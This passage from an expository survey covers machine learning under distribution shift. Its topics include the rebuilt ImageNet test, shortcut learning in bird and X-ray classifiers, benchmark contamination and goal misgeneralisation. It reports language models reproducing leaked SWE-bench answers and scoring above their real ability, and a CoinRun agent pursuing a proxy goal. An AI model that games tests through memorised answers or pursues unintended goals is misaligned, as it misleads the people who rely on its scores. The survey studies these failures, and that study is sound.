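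An alternative, PQ learning, lets the algorithm reject individual inputs. It must reject only a small share of inputs from the training distribution, and in use it must rarely accept an input that it then misclassifies. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that an efficient method for judging whole batches can be converted into an efficient method for judging single inputs, even though the second task seems harder. An algorithm that rejects a batch has found some difference between the two distributions. By repeating the test on smaller and smaller regions, the converted method can locate the inputs that are common in use but rare in training.

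In their basic form, both frameworks assume that one rule in the given class is correct for every input, in training and in use, so λ is zero. An alarm that receives true distances could then reject the moon's echoes as unfamiliar. If the alarm receives the same numbers from the moon as from a missile, no such rule exists and the guarantee does not apply. More general versions allow λ above zero but add it to the permitted error.

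*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the general guarantee. Suppose the data don't change and the best rule in the class has an error of 5 per cent. The sum of its source and target errors, λ, is then 10 per cent. The earlier guarantee added the best rule's training error to λ, allowing an error of up to about 15 per cent. The new one removes that extra term and allows up to about 10 per cent. It still includes λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case.

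Computing time is a further obstacle. Klivans and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the training distribution, efficient learning with either kind of rejection would be very hard even for rules that add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. An efficient algorithm would also solve a problem about learning logical formulas that has been open for decades. They avoid this difficulty for threshold rules by letting the algorithm request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the unlabelled batch, much as Valiant's program could consult an expert.

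## Measured losses on new data, and the effect of broader training

Theory sets few limits on how badly a classifier may do after its data change, so researchers have had to measure the loss. The best-known experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For almost a decade, computer scientists had judged image classifiers by their accuracy on the same ImageNet test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the original procedure exactly to make a second test set, and ran existing classifiers on it.

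### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The team collected photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, that users had uploaded at around the same time. They then gave paid online workers a task modelled on the original one. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class, such as a throne. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues mixed some of the old test photographs into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too, then picked new photographs with a similar spread of frequencies, ten for each class.

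Every classifier's accuracy was lower on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83 to 72 per cent. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop, because the new test set had 10,000 photographs.

Another possible cause was that researchers had overused the old test set. They had kept the designs that scored well on it, so the scores might partly have reflected its particular photographs. In that case the latest classifiers, after years of such tuning, should have gained little on the new test. But between AlexNet (2012) and the best classifier in the study, accuracy rose 26 points on the old test and 28 on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every classifier's old score by the same amount.

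They thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. To test this, they made two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs that more of the workers had selected. When the average selection frequency rose from 73 to 85 per cent, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. At 93 per cent, the classifiers did 2.1 points better than on the original test. All three sets had correct labels, yet accuracy varied by about 14 points across them.

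This left a puzzle, because the main test set had about the same measured selection frequency as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in that measurement. They compare it to matching fair coins to two-headed ones by flipping every coin ten times and keeping the fair coins that land heads each time, about one in a thousand. The two groups then have identical records, but the fair coins will land tails in half of later flips. Similarly, most photographs on Flickr are less clear than those in ImageNet, so a Flickr photograph with a high selection frequency among about ten workers had probably been lucky.

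Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 workers per photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old photographs and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

If they are right, the classifiers would have lost much less accuracy on a faithful copy of the test. The other eight points are still evidence about distribution shift, because a careful team tried to reproduce a documented distribution, failed, and could not detect the difference in its own data.

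### When the old score predicts the new one

Despite the drop, a classifier's accuracy on the old ImageNet test predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. In percentage points, the relationship was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for similar relationships elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. In one case, the researchers trained models to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. On a scale that stretches the differences near 0 and 100 per cent, a straight line relating the old scores to the new ones accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the new scores. Old statistical methods generally followed the same lines as neural networks. In the cases the team checked, more training examples from the old distribution moved a model further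 up its line but not off it.

The error on the new data was predictable even though it was far from the error on the old data. Nobody would expect this from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which lets engineers predict the new error closely only when it is about the same as the old one.

A simple model in the same paper produces such a line. Suppose the examples of two equally common classes form two clouds of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the midpoint. Let z be the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, divided by the spread of the cloud. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If the clouds are closer together in new data, so that each classifier's z is multiplied by 0.7, the accuracy becomes Φ(0.7z). A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent, and one with 99 per cent falls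 to 94.8 per cent.

The clouds may also drift in a random direction. When each example has very many measurements, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the drift hardly matters. But an opponent who knows the classifier could choose a direction that carries the clouds across its boundary, and the line would disappear. Anyone who uses the line to predict how a missile alarm would perform in a war is assuming that the enemy has not done this.

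The line can also fail without an opponent. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on the familiar hospitals scored from 50 to 95 per cent on the new one, where 50 per cent is chance. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that the relationship can reverse when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant details. The models that score best on the old distribution can then score worst on the new one.

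*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the regular cases to estimate accuracy on new data without new labels, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. If agreement on the new data follows a line, accuracy often follows a similar line. However, *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they failed on data where groups of examples carried strong spurious correlations, which predict the answer only by accident. The methods did not fail in this way when tested on each category of image separately. An engineer therefore needs to know that the data are free of such correlations before relying on these methods.

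### A missile detector at a new angle

The US Air Force had a much larger drop in a trial of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, included in a news digest by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reports that the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

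Simpson said he was more worried by the confidence than by the accuracy, and blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. A confidence score can stay high even when the inputs are unlike the training data. The account only summarizes an official's remarks and gives no sample size or definition of confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account can't show which of them caused the errors.

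A driverless-car company could respond to such a result by collecting pictures from more angles. But an air force can't easily photograph another country's missiles, and Defense One reports that researchers increasingly generate artificial pictures instead. Those pictures depend on someone's model of how a missile looks from above.

### What CLIP had seen before

Training on much broader data can reduce these losses in two ways. The data may include the kinds of input that used to be unfamiliar, or the system may learn something that also works on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. Both raise the score on a test of "new" data, but only the second would help with a kind of input missing from the training data.

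Much of the debate has concerned CLIP, an image classifier that OpenAI trained on a vast number of captioned pictures from the web. A user supplies the class names, and CLIP picks the one that best fits the picture. It did far better on drawings and other unusual pictures than classifiers that had similar accuracy on ImageNet but were trained only on its photographs.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on new data because its training set contained similar pictures. It removed every training picture that was more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own photographs were, then retrained the models. They lost little accuracy, which rules out near-copies of the test pictures as the main explanation. But the method removed only individual pictures, so a model could still have learned from many sketches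 that did not closely resemble the test sketches.

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined whole styles of picture instead. It concluded that CLIP's apparent robustness on two standard tests, one made up of sketches, often came from training on pictures in the same styles. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise warns that current tests may overestimate how well such models perform on really new data.

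Still, some of the benefit extends to unseen styles. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained some CLIP models on natural images only, and others on natural images plus every other style except the one tested. The models scored as follows on classes they had not seen in the tested style.

| Training pictures | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
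|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| All styles but the tested one | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |

The added variety improved the score on sketches by more than half but did not improve the score on paintings. Most of the improvement on sketches came from clip art and paintings. Quick drawings contributed little, even though they are also line drawings, so it is hard to guess in advance which extra data will help. Models that had trained on pictures similar to the tested ones still did better.

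Miller and colleagues found the same unevenness in models trained first on ImageNet and then on the task itself. The extra training improved their scores on both old and new data. For satellite images, the models stayed on the same line as those without the extra training. For wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new places, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, and that this variety helps with a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

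### Language models and leaked answers

Large language models are trained on so much text that outsiders can rarely tell whether a question is new to them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models from scratch, so that the researchers control all the training data. The paper tests chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, on problems that differ from the training problems in task, length or format. The written reasoning broke down as these differences grew, in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights. Larger existing models showed similar trends after further training on problems that were new to them.

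These experiments show that a model can produce orderly steps without having learned a more general procedure. They are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models. A model trained on a few narrow kinds of problem has little opportunity to learn anything general, whatever its size, and the CLIP experiments suggest that variety in the training data matters.

Tests of commercial models have the opposite fault when the test questions are already in the training data. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test examples had no part in training, and a model that remembers the answers can score far above its real ability. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that mentioning the name of the test raised their accuracy significantly. The paper attributes the gain to patterns learned from the public training questions and to test questions that had leaked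 into the training data.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test made up of 500 repairs to public software, had the same problem. A model receives a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden automatic tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one OpenAI model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task for at least some tasks. Google's model did so once when given only the task's identification number.

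The questioning model had the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The audit therefore shows that leaks occurred, but not how many points they added to each score.

Some of the hidden tests were also wrong. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description did not mention. A correct repair could fail for using another name, even though a model that had memorised the original repair would pass. The flawed problems come to about 82 of the 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent, compared with the best published score of 80.9 per cent.

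OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. In a later article, OpenAI noted that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether this rapid rise came from better programming, leaks or both.

### Unfamiliar games

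Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still generate millions of similar questions and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that this probably happened, by accident or design, with the foundation's two earlier tests, both sets of puzzles on coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the numbering nor the test's name.

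The foundation therefore built its third test from short games, and deliberately made the secret games different from the public examples. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it at their first attempt. If a typical person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit, so taking twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels, a model that completed only the first, in as many actions as a typical person, would score 6.7 per cent.

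When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from a minimal setup that is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only what it writes down.

Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness (the software that manages a model's memory and tools), one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its claims about artificial general intelligence on this higher score. The 62.7 per cent from the minimal setup is fairer for comparing models. But the difference suggests that many of Astra's failures in that setup came from losing track of its earlier work, since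 it could master almost all of the games when it kept its reasoning.

Part of the rise may come from training on similar games. Keeping the test games secret does not rule this out, and ARC Prize cannot inspect companies' training data. Such training could teach a model how to explore a grid and what kinds of rules to expect, which would make the test games more familiar.

However, a system that knows the format still has to work out the rules of each game. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and how each control moved them. In March, by contrast, strategies that researchers had hand-written for a few public games did not carry over reliably. One raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The September result is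 therefore good evidence that at least one system has become much better at working out unfamiliar rules, in addition to facing fewer unfamiliar inputs.

ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games also let a model press a button, see what changes and try something else, losing only a few points. There was no way to run such tests on a new echo at Thule.

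## Predictions that rest on accidental regularities

A classifier may lose accuracy because the new examples are harder, as probably happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test. It may also lose accuracy because it relied on a spurious correlation, a regularity that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most of camels show deserts. A network can get most of the training examples right by answering "cow" for green pictures and "camel" for beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

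### Why training favours the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using Waterbirds, a set of images they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appeared against water, and 95 per cent of landbirds appeared against land.

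Suppose one rule uses only the background, and another uses only the bird's shape. The shape rule is right 90 per cent of the time wherever the bird is, and its errors occur because some birds are small or partly hidden.

| Birds on their usual background | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% right | 90% right |
| 50% (no link) | 50% right | 90% right |
| 5% (link reversed) | 5% right | 90% right |

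Training reduces mistakes on the training set, so it favours the background rule. Using both clues doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5 per cent of the training pictures, and the reverse is true in 4.5 per cent, so the background is the better guide when the two disagree.

A model can also adopt a shortcut because it is easier to learn. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the colour of a background is visible across more of the picture than the shape of a bill. Once the background rule gets 95 per cent of the pictures right, only the few exceptions still favour a different rule. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds showed waterbirds on land.

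A test set from the same distribution has the same 95 per cent link, so the background rule scores higher on it than the shape rule. A larger test set would give the same ranking. Scoring the exceptions separately would reveal the problem, because the background rule gets all of them wrong. But someone has to think to sort the pictures by background, and if every waterbird in the collection were on water, there would be no exceptions to score.

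The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way got every training picture right, including the 56 exceptions. On new pictures its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average, but only 60.0 per cent in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They found a similar gap when a language model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictory sentences in the training data often contained words such as "never". The model scored 82.5 per cent on average but 65.7 per cent in its worst group.

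### Animals in new places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied how location affects image classifiers. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes. They trained classifiers on pictures from ten of the places and tested them on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new places. The error rate was 19.1 per cent at the familiar places and 41.0 per cent at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so label shift probably does not explain the difference.

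Backgrounds were only part of the cause. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1 per cent at places seen in training and 19.6 per cent at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places. The cameras and lighting also differed between places, and each box still contained some background.

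A year later, Beery, Morris and Yang proposed a practical solution in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019): use a general animal detector, then train a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a new method for this problem on pictures from the Serengeti and from the same American collection.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 in X-rays

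Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and also tested them on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana. The full dataset had 158,323 images. They measured performance by the area under the curve of true-positive against false-positive rates (AUC), which is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

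A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The higher figure owed much to the difference in pneumonia rates, which were 34.2 per cent in Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 per cent in the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

This figure follows from where the test X-rays were taken. About 92 per cent of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. If we pair an X-ray with pneumonia with one without it, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 74 per cent of the time (0.92 × 0.80), and the rule ranks these pairs correctly. In another 25 per cent of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the rule is right half the time by chance.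 The AUC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.25/2, or 0.86.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

Zech and colleagues then tested their explanation. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same sources and was 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a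 clue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Using X-rays from a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. A network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and the two had different rates of pneumonia.

In 2020 many developers of COVID-19 detectors took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays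 from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. This test used only one pair of images, but other methods also indicated that the networks relied on the markers.

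A network can score well at a new hospital and still rely on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, so a network trained to detect an infection could use any difference in infection rates between men and women. Zech and colleagues note that a network might learn to detect the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It might then score well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

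*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a collection of X-rays before anyone trains on it, using networks that detect particular shortcuts. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in a collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. The check covers only shortcuts that someone has built a detector for.

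### Equal scores, different rules

Relying on the difference between hospitals improved the pneumonia score, so the best-scoring rule would do so. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another cause of failure. Training is underspecified when many different rules have almost the same score on data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices then determine which rule the engineers get, and some of these rules may work much better in use than others.

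They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person remains infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. It is also 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two. But the first pair of values predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5 per cent.

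D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones. This is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because those lines relate models with widely different scores.

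How much accuracy varies between seeds depends on how the data changes. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.2 points, but two of the classifiers gave different answers for about half of the photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect an eye disease, and the networks' results varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

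When a shortcut raises the score, engineers may have to accept a lower score to remove it. In cases of underspecification, a better rule can score just as well, so they may be able to avoid that loss. They still need a second test to identify the better rule, and someone has to decide what that test should vary.

### Comparing data from different sources

Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, is designed to find regularities that remain the same across several sources of data. For example, grass might appear in 80 per cent of cow pictures from one country and 90 per cent from another, while the cows look the same in both. Engineers usually shuffle examples together before training, which discards the information about how the sources differ.

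A version of one of their examples shows how the method works. Suppose the number of people on a beach depends on the temperature, and the number of parked cars depends on the number of people. Measured as differences from their averages, in suitable units,

people = temperature + noise with variance v

cars = people + noise with variance 1

and the temperature also has variance v. If v is 10, predicting the number of people from the temperature alone gives an average squared error of 10. The best rule that uses both clues is 0.09 × temperature + 0.91 × cars, and its error is only 0.91, so ordinary training will rely mainly on the cars. If the car park then closes and the counter stays at its average reading, the error of this rule rises to about 18, while that of the temperature rule remains 10.

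Suppose v is 20 at another beach. The best weights for the two clues change to 0.05 and 0.95, but the best weight for the temperature alone is 1 at both beaches. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a description of the inputs for which the same final weights are best everywhere. Here that means keeping the temperature and dropping the cars.

The method can't identify a shortcut that is equally strong in every source. If grass appeared in 90 per cent of the cow pictures from both countries, it would seem as stable as the cow's shape. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also notes that the main guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training sources.

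### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to reduce the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. At first this helped only partly with the birds and not at all with a set of face photographs, because the networks had already learned every training example and no group had much loss left to reduce. The method worked much better with a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting every example.

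| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

With the penalty, ordinary training sacrificed the rare group, because mistakes there cost little on average.

Worst-group training requires someone to name the suspected shortcut and label the training examples for it, though the labels need not be exact. In the photographs of faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's sex. With the correct labels for sex, worst-group accuracy was 86.7 per cent. When Sagawa and colleagues instead used labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, it was 78.9 per cent, compared with 37.8 per cent for ordinary training.

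*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed a method that needs less computation. Engineers retrain only the last layer of the trained network, on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The idea is that after ordinary training, the network can already detect the bird's shape but gives the background too much weight. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical and other data. They found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

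These methods can also fail if the rare group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species in the rare group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of accuracy on that group. It also pointed out that the original data mislabel three species of landbird as waterbirds. Part of the reported worst-group error may therefore come from wrong labels.

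### How much the remedies added

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image collections, including the camera-trap pictures. One of the nine was invariant risk minimisation, which both had helped to develop. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding back one source of pictures for the test. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the special methods overall. On four well-known collections, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best published results.

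Part of this advantage over earlier papers came from larger networks and more varied training pictures. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that many earlier papers did not explain how they chose each method's settings, so some may have used the test data. Engineers who have no data from the new source can't check which settings work best there. The result is less relevant to strong shortcuts, because in most of these collections the source of a picture is only weakly related to the right answer. Worst-group training had a clear advantage on Waterbirds, where the background is strongly related to the right answer.

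Group labels are harder to use with large language models and models that combine images and text, because nobody can label every regularity in data from much of the web. Broader data weaken a shortcut only if they contain enough exceptions to it. Two results described earlier suggest that accidental regularities still matter. In the *MIRAGE* study, mentioning a test's name raised accuracy, though leaked answers may explain part of the gain. Language models' written reasoning also broke down when the length or format of problems changed.

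### The agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect what a system does with its skills. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often still avoided the obstacles but missed the coin and went to the end.

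This is goal misgeneralisation, where the agent remains competent in the new setting but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. An agent that had lost its skill would instead die or get stuck on the way.

The number of coins collected can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will hit many of them by chance. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, but a simple baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent might have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

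Evidence on whether the coin influenced the agents is mixed. The 2021 experiments found that agents ran past the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined an agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all.

A little variety in training can prevent the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then learned to collect coins anywhere. This remedy is easy once someone has noticed that the coin was always at the end of the level in the original training.

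### An omitted fact and an acquired rule

The specification in CoinRun was correct, because the agent earned its reward only from the coin. Smith's factoring program had the opposite problem, since it met its specification but the specification did not express what the programmer wanted. At Thule, the engineers' description of the sky left out the moon, and the computer followed the rules they had written. The Waterbirds data had a similar gap, with few pictures of waterbirds on land, but in that case training produced a rule about backgrounds that nobody had written.

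This makes the error harder to find by review. Someone who knew about the moon could have objected to the requirements for Thule, but nobody wrote down that a left-right marker indicates COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues had to alter X-rays and measure how the output changed.

On the other hand, the error can be easier to correct than the one at Thule, where the engineers had to change the radar because the moon and a missile could produce the same numbers. A picture of a gull in a forest still shows the gull, so better examples or a different training method can lead to the right rule without a new camera.

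But someone must first decide which regularities are accidental, and this depends on where people will use the system. A classifier that relies on water in the background would work well for a birdwatcher at the lakes where the training pictures were taken, but no one can tell from the data alone whether the birdwatcher will go anywhere else.

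## Systems that assume their list of possibilities is complete

A classifier trained to tell cows from camels will label even a picture of a tractor "cow" or "camel", because its designers gave it no other labels. Better training pictures of cows and camels would not change this. The designers treated their list of classes as complete, an assumption that logicians examined in databases in the 1970s.

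### No listed flight, no flight

The closed-world assumption is the rule that whatever is not listed or derivable is false or does not exist. Raymond Reiter introduced the rule, and in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) he illustrates it by asking whether Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. If an airline's database had no such entry, he would conclude that it does not.

Suppose a database contains three flights.

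| Flight | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Toronto | Vancouver |
| 410 | Toronto | Montreal |
| 870 | Montreal | Paris |

Suppose someone asks whether any flight goes directly from Vancouver to Paris, and the database lists none. Ordinary logic gives no answer, because there could be a direct flight that nobody entered in the database. Reiter calls this the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, the program looks for a proof that such a flight exists, finds none and answers "no".

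Treating every unlisted statement as false saves a lot of work. For an airline with 100 flights and 50 cities, there are 100 × 50 × 49 = 245,000 possible statements that a particular flight goes from one city to another. If each flight has one route, only 100 of them are true, and the airline does not have to enter the other 244,900 as false.

Reiter pointed out that the rule assumes complete knowledge of the subject, which he thought was justified in most applications. A timetable is a good example, because the airline decides which flights exist. But if a clerk forgets to enter a new flight from Vancouver to Paris, the program will still answer "no", and the wrong answer will look the same as the earlier correct one.

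In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) lists a separate assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. A clerk who checked every pair of listed cities would find the missing flight to Paris but would not discover that Toulouse was missing from the list.

The rule can also produce contradictions when knowledge is partial. Suppose the database records only that flight 500 leaves from either Toronto or Montreal. The program can't prove that the flight leaves from Toronto or that it leaves from Montreal, so it rules out both, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose facts and rules never leave such alternatives open. Sensor readings often leave them open. For example, an echo at Thule could have come from either a missile or the moon.

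### What could stop a boat

John McCarthy found a related difficulty in describing actions, called the qualification problem. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition, so nobody can list all the preconditions of an action, and a rule meant to include them all would be almost impossible to apply.

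McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking to a bridge upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. The same solver could reject the correct answer because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

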